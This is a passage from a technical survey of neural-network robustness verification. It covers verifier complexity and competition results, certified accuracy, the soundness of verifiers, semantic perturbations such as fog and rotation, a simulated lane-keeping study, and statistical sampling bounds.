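None of these methods is known to be fast on every network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a 2017 proof by Katz and co-workers that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. The proof turns 3-SAT puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, every clause joins three conditions with "or", such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all the clauses. With true as 1 and false as 0, the unit ReLU(b − a − c) returns 0 if the example clause holds and 1 if it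 fails. ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out values between 0 and 1. One output of the network adds up the clause units, and another adds up these expressions. Some input makes both outputs zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known method does that.

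Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 186 problems about small networks with five inputs and 300 units, used for aircraft collision avoidance. Early verifiers took from seconds to days per problem and never finished some. In 2026, three verifiers each solved all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

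### The bracket around the true figure

For a whole test set, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack enclose the true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and robustly:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The size of the undecided part between the two scores depends on the verifier, the attack and the time limit as well as on the network.

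Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, show that the choice of verifier strongly affects how many inputs can be proved robust. On MNIST images, a slow verifier proved 22% of the inputs robust in 156 minutes. Attacks showed that at most 48% could be robust, so 26% remained undecided. The researchers then ran a fast verifier first on the same network and used the slow one only on the inputs that remained unproved. The combination proved 36% robust in 72 minutes and left 12% undecided.

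Maleki and Adibi's cascade tries the fastest verifier first and stops at the first success, since one valid proof is enough, whichever verifier finds it. This saves time, but it also raises certified accuracy, which is surprising because the slower verifier computes tighter bounds and should prove everything that the faster one can. The faster verifier proved 14% of inputs, the slower one 22%, and the cascade 36%, so the two apparently had almost no proved inputs in common. Maleki and Adibi explain that the slower method often failed to converge, and that training a network for one kind of bound can make it hard to verify with another. They also describe robust inputs without a proof as "verified as non-robust", although a failed proof only leaves an input undecided.

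The rule has a drawback. If one verifier in the cascade sometimes reports false proofs, the cascade accepts every one of them.

### How much stays undecided

Exact methods can decide whether a small network is robust at every test input. In 2019 Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake applied mixed-integer programming to an MNIST classifier at a perturbation radius of 0.1. They found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved the network robust at all the others.

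On larger networks, there is still a gap between the lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six convolutional networks trained to make robustness provable. α,β-CROWN ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy because it counts every undecided image as robust.

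| Images and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
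| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 images (5%) timed out, and these alone took nearly 35 days of computing. The timeouts leave the ranges overlapping in all three pairs, so the proofs don't settle which network is more robust on these test images. At the smaller radius, for example, the standard CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but its upper limit is lower. The figures would also vary with another test set or training run.

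The radii are also tiny. A radius of 2/255 is about 0.008 on the 0 to 1 scale, or two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. At 8/255 few images stay undecided, probably because training for the larger radius produced networks that are easier to bound. That training also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 points.

The contest has grown since Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted eight teams and 25 groups of problems in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 groups, and in its main track α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The people who propose the problems select them for difficulty, so the remaining 6% is not an estimate of what would stay undecided on an ordinary test set. For two networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights that sort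 photographs into 100 classes, the proposers removed every image for which basic CROWN could find a proof. Of the 200 images left, the best tool settled 160 within 100 seconds each.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs an attack and computes linear bounds once, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples (85% of the winner's total) but only 544 proofs (27%). Most counterexamples in these problems are easy to find, but most proofs need a branching search.

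Troxell and colleagues studied why particular problems time out. In a set of 90 MNIST problems, the hardest 16 had interval bounds several orders of magnitude looser than the rest. In another set, when at most two of five verifiers could prove a problem, the lead of the original class depended on more than 1,000 pixel values at once. A large share of units that could be either on or off made timeouts more likely, but it mattered little when only a few input values affected the lead. These results fit the worked example, where loose bounds caused the difficulty in a region where the network was safe.

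Memory is also a limit, because bound propagation needs the weights and several large tables of coefficients on the same graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two processors and reassembled each layer's weights only when needed. This reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. During branching, however, the adjustable slopes take up most of the memory, and their method does not split these.

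### Proving several test inputs together

A test set often contains many similar images, and most verifiers analyze each one from scratch. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen built a complete verifier, BaVerLy, that verifies similar images together in small groups.

Joining the ε-balls at the input works badly because the MNIST test images are far apart. Any simple region containing two balls also contains many other images, some of which the network may classify differently. Later layers discard much of the detail that distinguishes one handwritten 7 from another, so Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen bound each ball separately up to a chosen inner layer and combine the results there. They decide which balls to group by comparing which units each original image activates.

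If the joint proof succeeds, it covers every ball in the group. If it fails, the solver identifies one ball that may not be robust. BaVerLy examines that ball alone and continues with the rest of the group, reusing what it has already calculated. It also adjusts the group size according to which sizes have worked so far.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this method was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, and at best 4.1 times as fast, taking 6 hours instead of 24. The time saved can go towards verifying more test images or trying to resolve the undecided ones. A joint proof also holds for any other input whose values at the inner layer fall inside the combined region, but no one has a description of which images those are, so the method does not usefully cover the space between the test images.

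### When a reported proof is wrong

The bracket holds only if the verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a proof of a false property. A false proof can push certified accuracy above the true figure. Such errors are hard to notice because a claim about infinitely many inputs can't be checked as quickly as a counterexample, which takes one run of the network.

Rounding can invalidate a proof, because most verifiers assume the network computes with real numbers, while the network in use has limited precision and rounds after every operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the ReLU. In exact arithmetic, the function always increases. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, its value drops from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at an input about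 three millionths larger. A proof in exact arithmetic that the function never decreases is therefore false for the network as it runs on a computer.

The order of operations also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently, and software libraries reorder sums for speed. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity argue that careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this, because it guarantees the result only for the network computed in exact arithmetic. To fool verifiers, they built networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. In an ordinary network, rounding is most likely to invalidate a proof that succeeds by a tiny margin.

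Ordinary programming errors can also make a verifier's answers wrong. In the main track of the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. For nnenum and NeuralSAT, that is between 3 and 4% of their definite answers. Agate had 955, which its author attributes to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. These counts include claimed counterexamples that were missing or failed the check, so they overstate the number of false proofs. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with no recorded incorrect results.

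A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and can detect a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. The entry SobolBox samples the network, searches for extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if the extremes it finds are acceptable. Its author calls these answers unsound, but the organisers still credited it with 204 proofs, and it had only two incorrect results. Most of those 204 properties were probably true, but SobolBox had not proved them.

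The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed a counterexample to miss the stated conditions by a small amount, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other submitted a counterexample to it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output misses the output condition by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still earns points but no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

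Problems with known answers test soundness better. The contest includes 100 networks that encode logic puzzles, half with a solution and half without. It also includes SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems on two networks. Some of these problems contain planted counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of them must be wrong.

Troxell and colleagues did the reverse, building 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction. One design uses pairs of units whose inputs always add up to a positive number, so at least one unit in each pair is on. The score of the correct class depends on the larger output in each pair and never falls to zero. Bounds computed for each unit separately allow both units in a pair to be off, so they don't show that the score stays above zero.

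Five leading verifiers each had ten minutes per problem on a machine without a graphics processor. In total, α,β-CROWN gave the right answer on 193 of the 225 problems and NeuralSAT on 188. The other three scored lower, partly because they could not read some of the network types. Even the best verifier failed to prove about one in seven robust cases. These problems are harder than typical ones, but the results show that an undecided input may still be robust.

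Some of the verifiers' answers were wrong. When the radius was 99.9% of the exact robustness radius, several verifiers reported counterexamples that do not exist, mostly because of their numerical tolerances. In a separate trial with networks that were not robust, Troxell and colleagues found that a popular verifier reported false proofs. The developers have since fixed the cause, a bug in how the verifier handled properties that can fail in several alternative ways, such as when the network could choose any of nine other classes. False proofs are more serious than false counterexamples because they can lead someone to trust an unsafe network, while false counterexamples mainly waste time.

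A verifier can guard against rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding can only widen the range, but a few borderline proofs then fail. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, offers this protection on an ordinary processor, but it relies on graphics processors for large networks.

A verifier can also write out its proof for an independent program to check. For the three-unit network, the record would be short, listing two pieces that together cover the range, with the bounds s and 1 − s. For a hard image, it would have to list every branch of the search, and the checker would have to go through them all. Ladner and colleagues describe making these records compulsory as a longer-term goal for the contest.

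The most thorough remedy is to verify the program that actually runs, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tried eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known answers, the largest of which was a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five definite answers was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Software verification therefore cannot yet replace the real-number proofs, which work on networks with up to millions of weights.

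Ordinary tests provide a safeguard that takes less work. The verifier ACT compares its computed bounds with the outputs of sampled runs, and a single output outside the bounds reveals an error in the verifier.

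## Proof over physical disturbances: failures between tested strengths

Most of the proofs described so far concern ε-balls, which describe fog, nightfall or a tilted camera poorly. A ball large enough to include such a change also includes many images that the disturbance could never produce, and those images alone can make a proof fail.

### Why a ball describes darkness badly

Suppose a steering network relies on the contrast between a lane marking and the road beside it. In daylight the marking has a brightness of 0.9 and the road 0.5, so the contrast is 0.4. Dusk lowers both by 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.1, and the contrast stays at 0.4 throughout. The smallest ball around the daylight image that contains the dusk image has ε = 0.4. It also contains an image in which the marking has fallen to 0.5 and the road has risen to 0.9, which reverses the contrast. A verifier would correctly report that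 this reversal is possible within the ball, although dusk doesn't cause it.

The blend x(s) from the first section avoids the problem. It is the clear image plus s times a fixed list of pixel differences, so one network layer can compute it. With this layer in front, the steering network has one input, s, and a verifier can bound its output over a range of strengths, as it did for the three-unit network. In the contrast example, the marking is 0.9 − 0.4s and the road is 0.5 − 0.4s. With straight-line bounds, the two terms in s cancel, and the computed contrast is exactly 0.4 at every strength.

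In *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) measured how much the choice of perturbation set matters. When they converted a change in lightness into separate pixel changes, an ordinary ball verifier proved one CIFAR-10 network robust to shifts of up to 0.00043 on average, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Treating lightness as a single number raised this average to 0.047, and splitting its range into pieces raised it to 0.244. A grid search found failures at 0.263 on average, so only a small range of shifts was left undecided.

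### Two roads and four steering networks

Ghalan and colleagues used a one-parameter family to check whether a car would stay in its lane. Their networks steer a Tesla Model 3 in the CARLA driving simulator, using its front camera, at a constant 20 mph. The car drives a highway loop in both directions and a 1.42-mile lap of an urban arterial road with tighter bends.

For each road, the researchers trained one network on clear conditions only and another on clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. I call these the clear-trained and mixed-trained networks. All four are small, with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU units, because computing bounds takes more computation for larger networks. The researchers trained each one to imitate a larger network, which they did not verify.

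The researchers rendered the frame pairs for the blends at regular positions along each route. They needed a simulator because two real drives differ in viewpoint and traffic as well as weather.

The next step was to decide how much steering error is acceptable. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, so a centred car can move 0.668 m (2.19 ft) sideways before it leaves the lane. If a steering error of e radians persists for T seconds, the car gradually turns away from the lane direction, and its sideways movement is

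y = v² · T² · e / (2L)

where v is the speed (8.94 m/s) and L is the distance between the axles (3.005 m). With T = 1.85 s, the car uses up its 0.668 m when e is about 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees. The network expresses steering as a fraction of 70 degrees, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

T represents how long a steering error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. The researchers fitted T = 1.85 s to the highway laps, using the steering error at which cars began to leave the lane, and used the same value for the arterial road.

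For the proof, they divided the range of strengths at each position into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound how far the disturbance could move the steering from its value on the clear frame. The bias is the average of these deviations along the route, divided by the tolerance. A case is proved if the bounds guarantee that its bias stays between −1 and 1. They used an average because an earlier version, which judged each network by its worst frame, rejected networks that drove well.

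The proof allows the disturbance to have a different strength at each position. The arterial route has 133 positions, so even ten strengths at each would give 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier covers them all in a few minutes because the bias is an average over positions, which is largest when each position's deviation is largest. It can therefore check each position separately, with 16 pieces per position and 133 × 16 = 2,128 in total.

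### Driving compared with proof

The researchers drove three laps for each combination of network, road and condition, always with the disturbance at full strength. A lap counted as a failure if any part of the car left the lane.

| Road | Network | Condition | Driving | Largest drift (ft) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear-trained | fog | passed | 1.32 | yes |
| Highway | clear-trained | night | failed | left lane | no |
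| Highway | clear-trained | low sun | failed | left lane | no |
| Highway | mixed-trained | fog | passed | 0.37 | yes |
| Highway | mixed-trained | night | passed | 0.85 | yes |
| Highway | mixed-trained | low sun | passed | 0.54 | yes |
| Arterial | clear-trained | fog | failed | left lane | no |
| Arterial | clear-trained | night | failed | left lane | no |
| Arterial | clear-trained | low sun | failed | left lane | no |
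| Arterial | mixed-trained | fog | passed | 1.95 | no |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | night | passed | 1.00 | no |
| Arterial | mixed-trained | low sun | passed | 2.19 | yes |

All four networks also passed in clear conditions, with drifts of 0.39 to 1.37 ft. A proof would be meaningless there because the deviation from the clear frame is zero by definition.

The driving and proof results agree in 10 of the 12 cases, and the network passed its driving test in every case with a proof. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers verified a mixed-trained network only after it had passed all its driving tests, which settled six of the 12 driving results in advance. They had also fitted T to the highway, where all six cases agree. A much cruder rule, that a network passes in the conditions it was trained on and fails in the others, correctly predicts 11 of the 12 driving results.

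The results are also specific to these networks. When the researchers trained 16 more mixed-trained networks for the arterial road, none passed a stricter driving test, and every one that reached the fog laps failed there. The network in the table may therefore have passed in fog by luck, so its missing proof looks less like a false alarm.

### Failures at intermediate strengths

Ghalan and colleagues then looked for the strengths that produced the worst bias. On the highway, no intermediate strength was worse than full strength when the whole route had the same strength. On the arterial road, some were:

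| Arterial case | Driving | Bias at full strength | Worst bias at any single strength | Bias with strengths varying along the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained, fog | failed | 0.69 | 1.01 at s = 0.41 | not needed |
| Clear-trained, low sun | failed | 0.37 | 1.87 at s = 0.60 | not needed |
| Mixed-trained, fog | passed | within limit | within limit | 1.179 |
| Mixed-trained, night | passed | within limit | within limit | −1.210 |

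The researchers conclude from the first two rows that the failures occurred between the tested strengths. Someone who calculated the bias only at full strength would have approved the clear-trained network in both conditions, even though it left the lane on every lap.

But the car drove those laps at full strength, where the bias was 0.69 and 0.37 and the criterion predicted success, so the criterion was wrong about those laps. Its overall prediction was right only because of strengths at which nobody drove. The highway's low-sun failure seems to follow the same pattern, since the only violation the researchers describe there occurs when the strength varies along the road. An ordinary drive at full strength had already revealed all of these failures. The study contains no case in which a network passed at full strength but broke the limit at a single intermediate strength.

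Averaging over the whole lap could explain why the criterion missed the failures at full strength. An error of ten times the tolerance would push the car out of its lane in about 0.6 seconds, but if it occurred at only two of the 133 positions, it would add 0.15 to the bias. So the car could leave its lane at one bend even if its average error over the lap was low. The criterion also allows the disturbance alone to cause the full 2.19 ft of drift, although the clear-trained network already drifted by up to 1.37 ft on the arterial road without any disturbance.

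Some of the arterial results depend heavily on T. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 s raises it by 1.1%, about enough to bring the fog figure of 1.01 back within the limit. Ghalan and colleagues report that the highway verdicts stay the same over a wide range of T, including the roughly 1.5 s that drivers take to react to a surprise, so the highway data can't be used to determine which value in that range is right. At T = 1.5 s, the four biases that exceed the limit would become 0.66, 1.23, 0.78 and −0.80. Only the low-sun case would still exceed it, which makes that case the study's best evidence for a weakness at an intermediate strength.

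The two mixed-trained cases are easier to interpret, because the researchers found actual sequences of strengths that take the network's average steering outside the limit. Even a better verifier could not have proved the property. The laps don't contradict this, because each lap had the same strength throughout. It is less clear whether the violations matter on a real road. Fog does come in patches, but in these sequences every position has whichever strength pushes the steering furthest in one direction. The fog can therefore go from nothing to full strength within about 14 m, the distance between neighbouring positions. Limiting how quickly the strength can change would make the set of sequences more realistic.

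The averaging that helps the verifier also lets a tester find the worst bias among such combinations on a grid of strengths, though they are impossible to drive and Ghalan and colleagues say they are impossible to sample. Running the network on 11 blends at each of the 133 positions takes 1,463 runs. Averaging the largest deviation from each position then gives the worst bias over all 11¹³³ combinations on that grid. The grid includes s = 0.6, so this test would have found the low-sun violation without a proof. It can't rule out a larger deviation between two neighbouring strengths, but the verifier did rule this out in the five cases with a proof.

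### Does half a blend look like half the fog?

The proofs cover every blend of two frames, but the strengths in between need not look like real weather. In the standard physical model of fog, light from an object fades with distance, and grey light scattered by the fog replaces it. If full fog lets through a fraction t of an object's light, fog of half the density lets through √t. Consider a nearby kerb with t = 0.81 and a distant bridge with t = 0.01:

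| | Kerb | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 100% |
| Fog of half the density | 90% | 10% |
| Blend at s = 0.5 | 90.5% | 50.5% |
| Full fog | 81% | 1% |

The blend is nearly right for the kerb but leaves the bridge five times as visible as it should be. This may matter little for these networks, whose input is only a close crop of the road, but it would matter more for a network that detects distant vehicles.

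The other disturbances have similar problems. CARLA switches on the car's headlights at night, so a blend halfway to night has headlights at half power. In the arterial frames with the full low-sun disturbance, the terrain shades the whole road. As a real sun sinks, the shadow's edge moves across the road, but in the blends the whole road darkens evenly. The strength of 0.60, which gave the worst bias, probably doesn't correspond to any position of the sun. The researchers left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that changes over time.

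The researchers first tried a physical fog formula instead of blends. Its images matched CARLA's fog fairly well (R² = 0.848, where 1 is a perfect match), but they abandoned it because the networks reacted far more strongly to these images than to the rendered fog. The blends could have the same problem, since two images can look alike and still produce different steering. The researchers don't report comparing the networks' steering on blends and rendered fog at intermediate strengths. It would be simple to render thinner fog, make that comparison, and then drive the laps.

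### Colour, brightness and rotation

Mohapatra and colleagues had already encoded hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation changes as extra layers in front of the network. For rotation, the enumeration tool VeriVis relied on rounding that leaves only finitely many images. Most software instead calculates each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, so the image changes continuously with the angle and no finite list of tests can cover every rotated image.

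Rotation is harder to verify than a blend. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on straight-line bounds verifies a set of images in one pass, it also verifies every average of those images. A blend follows a straight line through the space of images, so these averages are already in the set, but rotation follows a curve, so they can fall outside it. The average of two very different rotations is a double exposure that may resemble another class, in which case the proof fails even if the network classifies every real rotation correctly. The remedy is again to split the range of angles into smaller pieces.

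For a traffic-sign network, one pass over the whole range proved robustness only up to an average of 0.041°. Splitting the range into 0.5° pieces and subdividing each piece further raised the average to 31.53°, and a grid search found failures at 33.43°. For a CIFAR-10 network, the proofs reached an average of 14.81° and the grid search found failures at 37.53°, so most of the range below the known failures remained undecided. The proofs covered every angle up to the proved limit, including those between grid points, but they didn't reveal failures that the grid had missed.

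*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a more precise method that combines sampling with proof. DeepG rotates the image by a few sample angles and, for each pixel, finds a straight line just below the sampled brightness values. The brightness might dip below this line between samples, so DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant to calculate how far it could dip and lowers the line by that amount. A second line above the samples gives the upper bound. This is the covering bound again, with the Lipschitz constant calculated from the rotation formula and the image.

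Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, rewrote the method for graphics processors. For MNIST rotations of up to 30° in either direction, the time per image fell from 211 seconds to 0.40. Of the 100 images tested, the network classified 98 correctly without rotation. With pieces of 6°, they proved 86 images robust. With pieces of 1°, they proved all 98, including the 12 left undecided with 6° pieces. On a larger problem, a TinyImageNet network without special training for rotation, they could prove only 18 of 100 images robust to rotations of up to 5°.

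### Filters and changes of speed

In audio, an echo, a muffled microphone or a change of playback speed also alters many input values together. Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, call resistance to such coordinated changes structural robustness. They tested it on networks that recognise spoken commands, heart rhythms and images.

For filters, the researchers used the same construction as the steering study, with a number z that blends the original signal (z = 0) into the fully filtered one (z = 1). Time-warping, which changes the signal's speed, took more work. When a warp shifts the signal by a fraction of a sample, each new value is a weighted average of its neighbours, with weights max(0, 1 − |k|), where k is the distance to the neighbour. Verifiers handle the absolute value badly, so the researchers replaced |k| with ReLU(k) +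 ReLU(−k), which equals it. They also merged some layers, and together these changes let the verifier solve 947 time-warping problems, up from none.

The table gives the totals for the verifier NeuralSAT. In the last row, the researchers replaced each filter with separate ranges for the individual input values:

| Perturbation set | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
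| Filters and motion blur, one number z | 3,564 | 2,582 | 760 | 222 |
| Time-warping, one number z | 1,944 | 947 | 0 | 997 |
| The same filters as separate ranges | 3,564 | 0 | 3,546 | 18 |

The separate ranges led to no proofs. Duong and colleagues treat the counterexamples in that row as spurious because none is a filtered version of the original input. They acknowledge that tighter ranges might have done better.

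They say their method "successfully verifies 78%" of the properties in the first two rows, but that figure combines the 64% they proved with the 14% they disproved. The other 22% were left undecided. They also found no time-warping counterexamples and take this as a sign that the warps preserve the structure of the signal. That conclusion is premature because more than half of those problems were undecided. At the strongest warps, they proved only 19 of 360 properties for the speech networks, and the other 341 timed out.

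Testing a grid of values of z would probably have found many of the 760 failures, but it could not have produced any of the 3,529 proofs. How well these sets match a physical change depends on the filter. For an echo, the halfway point is a quieter echo, which can occur in practice. The halfway point for motion blur is a sharp picture with a long, faint smear over it, whereas a camera that moved half as far would record a shorter smear.

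A set with one parameter also leaves out small irregularities in real recordings, such as a noisy pixel in a foggy frame. A later method by the same group covers filter-like distortion and independent pixel noise at the same time (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*).

### Scenes from a generative model

All these sets start from a particular image or recording, but Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, start from a description of the scene. Their perception network estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. They used 10,000 simulator images to train a second network, the decoder, to draw the camera image for a given distance and angle of the car. They then joined the two networks into one that takes a distance and an angle and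 outputs the estimated distance.

Because the true distance is part of the input, a verifier can prove correctness as well as stability. The estimate must differ from the true distance by less than 0.25 m. Serrano and colleagues divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells, each about 13 cm by half a degree. They tested the centre of each cell and, where the test passed, used a verifier to search for a proof covering every position in the cell. Testing the centres alone would have missed a failure elsewhere in a cell.

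The proofs hold only for images that the decoder generates. These are 16 × 16 pixels, and their average similarity to the simulator's images was 0.823, where 1 means identical. If the decoder leaves out a shadow or a worn patch of paint, the proofs don't cover it. In the steering study, the images at both ends of each blend came directly from the simulator, and only those in between might have been inaccurate. With a decoder, every image is an approximation, even at positions where the researchers had collected data.

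## Random sampling: what perturbation tests without a failure establish

Random sampling requires only a way to run the network, whereas most of the proofs described so far need the network's weights and a verifier that can complete them. The tester draws perturbations at random from P(x), runs the network on each and counts the failures. This can support the claim that a random perturbation fails with probability at most p, which is weaker than local stability, the claim that no perturbation fails.

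The value of p depends on how likely each perturbation is, so the tester must choose a probability distribution over the perturbation set. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) calls this distribution the input model. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction correct, which is 1 − p.

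### Almost no failures and no failures

In the three-unit network with tolerance 0.4, strengths between 0.45 and 0.55 fail. If every strength from 0 to 1 is equally likely, p is 0.1. With a tolerance of 0.499, only strengths between 0.4995 and 0.5005 fail, and p is 0.001. If the output had to stay strictly below 0.5, only the strength 0.5 would fail, so p would be exactly zero even though the property would still be false.

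With many pixels, the two claims can differ much more. Suppose the original class's lead is a sum of 784 pixel values with equal weights. An attacker shifts every pixel in the harmful direction, so the 784 effects add up, whereas independent random changes mostly cancel. For uniform noise, the radius at which one perturbation in 1,000 changes the class is nearly 16 times the radius at which an attacker first succeeds.

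Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that the probability is the better target when nobody is attacking the network. They consider local robustness too strong, because one wildly unlikely perturbation violates it, and also too weak, because it covers only the chosen inputs. Their alternative covers all inputs at once. Draw x and x' from the distribution of real inputs, and consider only pairs at most δ apart. The network is probabilistically robust if

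|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ k · |x' − x| with probability at least 1 − ε

where ε is here a probability, not a radius. This is the Lipschitz condition with a few exceptions allowed. In a short position paper, *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso add that training is itself a random process, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly everywhere.

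The definition is hard to apply to images, because real images are rarely close together. A tester would have to draw a very large number of pairs of MNIST digits to find a pair within 0.1 of each other. Most later work instead draws one real input and perturbs it.

### The zero-failure bound

If a random perturbation fails with probability p, then N independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 0.001 or more, this is at most 0.999ᴺ, which first drops below 5% at N = 2,995. So if p ≥ 0.001, a tester who requires all 2,995 tests to pass will accept the network at most 5% of the time. "95% confidence that p is below 0.001" refers to this limit on the error rate, not to the probability that a particular network has p below 0.001, which also depends on how common such networks are.

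As a rule of thumb, it takes 3/p random tests without a failure to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. A limit of 0.01 takes 299 tests, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million. These numbers don't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. For a limit of 0.001, 2,995 tests are enough whether the perturbations vary only fog strength or span a box in 784 dimensions, which no grid could cover.

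In the running example with tolerance 0.4, the probability that 20 uniform random tests all miss the failing tenth is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. It takes 29 tests to bring this below 5%. Twenty evenly spaced strengths from 0 to 1 would certainly hit the failing tenth, so a grid is better for a single parameter.

The bound holds only if the tests are independent and their number is fixed in advance. If the tester instead keeps drawing new sets of 2,995 until one is free of failures, a network with p = 0.001 has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A plan can allow for failures if it does so from the start. For example, 4,742 tests with at most one failure also give 95% confidence that p is below 0.001, although even one failure disproves local stability.

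A failure rate of 0.001 may still be too high. At that rate, a network that processes 30 camera frames a second fails about once every 33 seconds on average.

### Noise radii from samples and from proofs

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, apply a method from control engineering called the scenario approach. They draw N noisy versions of an image, compute the original class's lead over one rival class in each, and take the smallest lead. If it isn't negative, they certify that noise lets the rival overtake with probability at most p₀. The certificate is wrong with probability at most α, provided that

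N ≥ (2/p₀) · (ln(1/α) + 1)

For p₀ = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the scenario approach needs 25,026 tests. But if the smallest lead is zero or more, no test failed, so the zero-failure bound gives the same guarantee from 11,508 tests. The scenario approach is more useful for locating an output than for this yes-or-no question. In a companion paper, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020), 291 tests are enough to find an ellipse that contains a network's two outputs with probability at least 0.9, at the same α.

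Anderson and Sojoudi repeated the test at different radii to find the largest noise box that passed. The table compares some of their radii for MNIST networks with radii that hold for every perturbation, and with radii from *PROVEN* (2018), which combines a verifier's linear bounds with the noise distribution.

| Hidden layers | Every perturbation | At most 0.1% fail, PROVEN | At most 0.1% fail, sampled |
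|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 units | 0.027 | 0.049 | 0.350 |
| 2 of 1,024 units | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.607 |
| 4 of 1,024 units | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.569 |

In the last row, the sampled radius is 59 times the worst-case one, partly because the worst-case bound is loose. Anderson and Sojoudi describe the worst-case column as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it comes from an algorithm that only guarantees a minimum for that distance, and such bounds get looser as networks get deeper. The rest of the gap reflects a real difference between worst-case and random perturbations. At radii above 0.5, the boxes around digits of different classes overlap at a uniformly grey image, which rules out local robustness, but random noise almost never comes near that image.

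The sampled radii are averages over ten images, with one randomly chosen incorrect class per image. An MNIST digit has nine incorrect classes, so the probability of any misclassification could be up to nine times the certified 0.1%.

### Few inputs with many perturbations

The tests so far have all perturbed a single image, so their 2,995 successes limit p for that image only. A claim about the network in use requires sampling inputs as well as perturbations.

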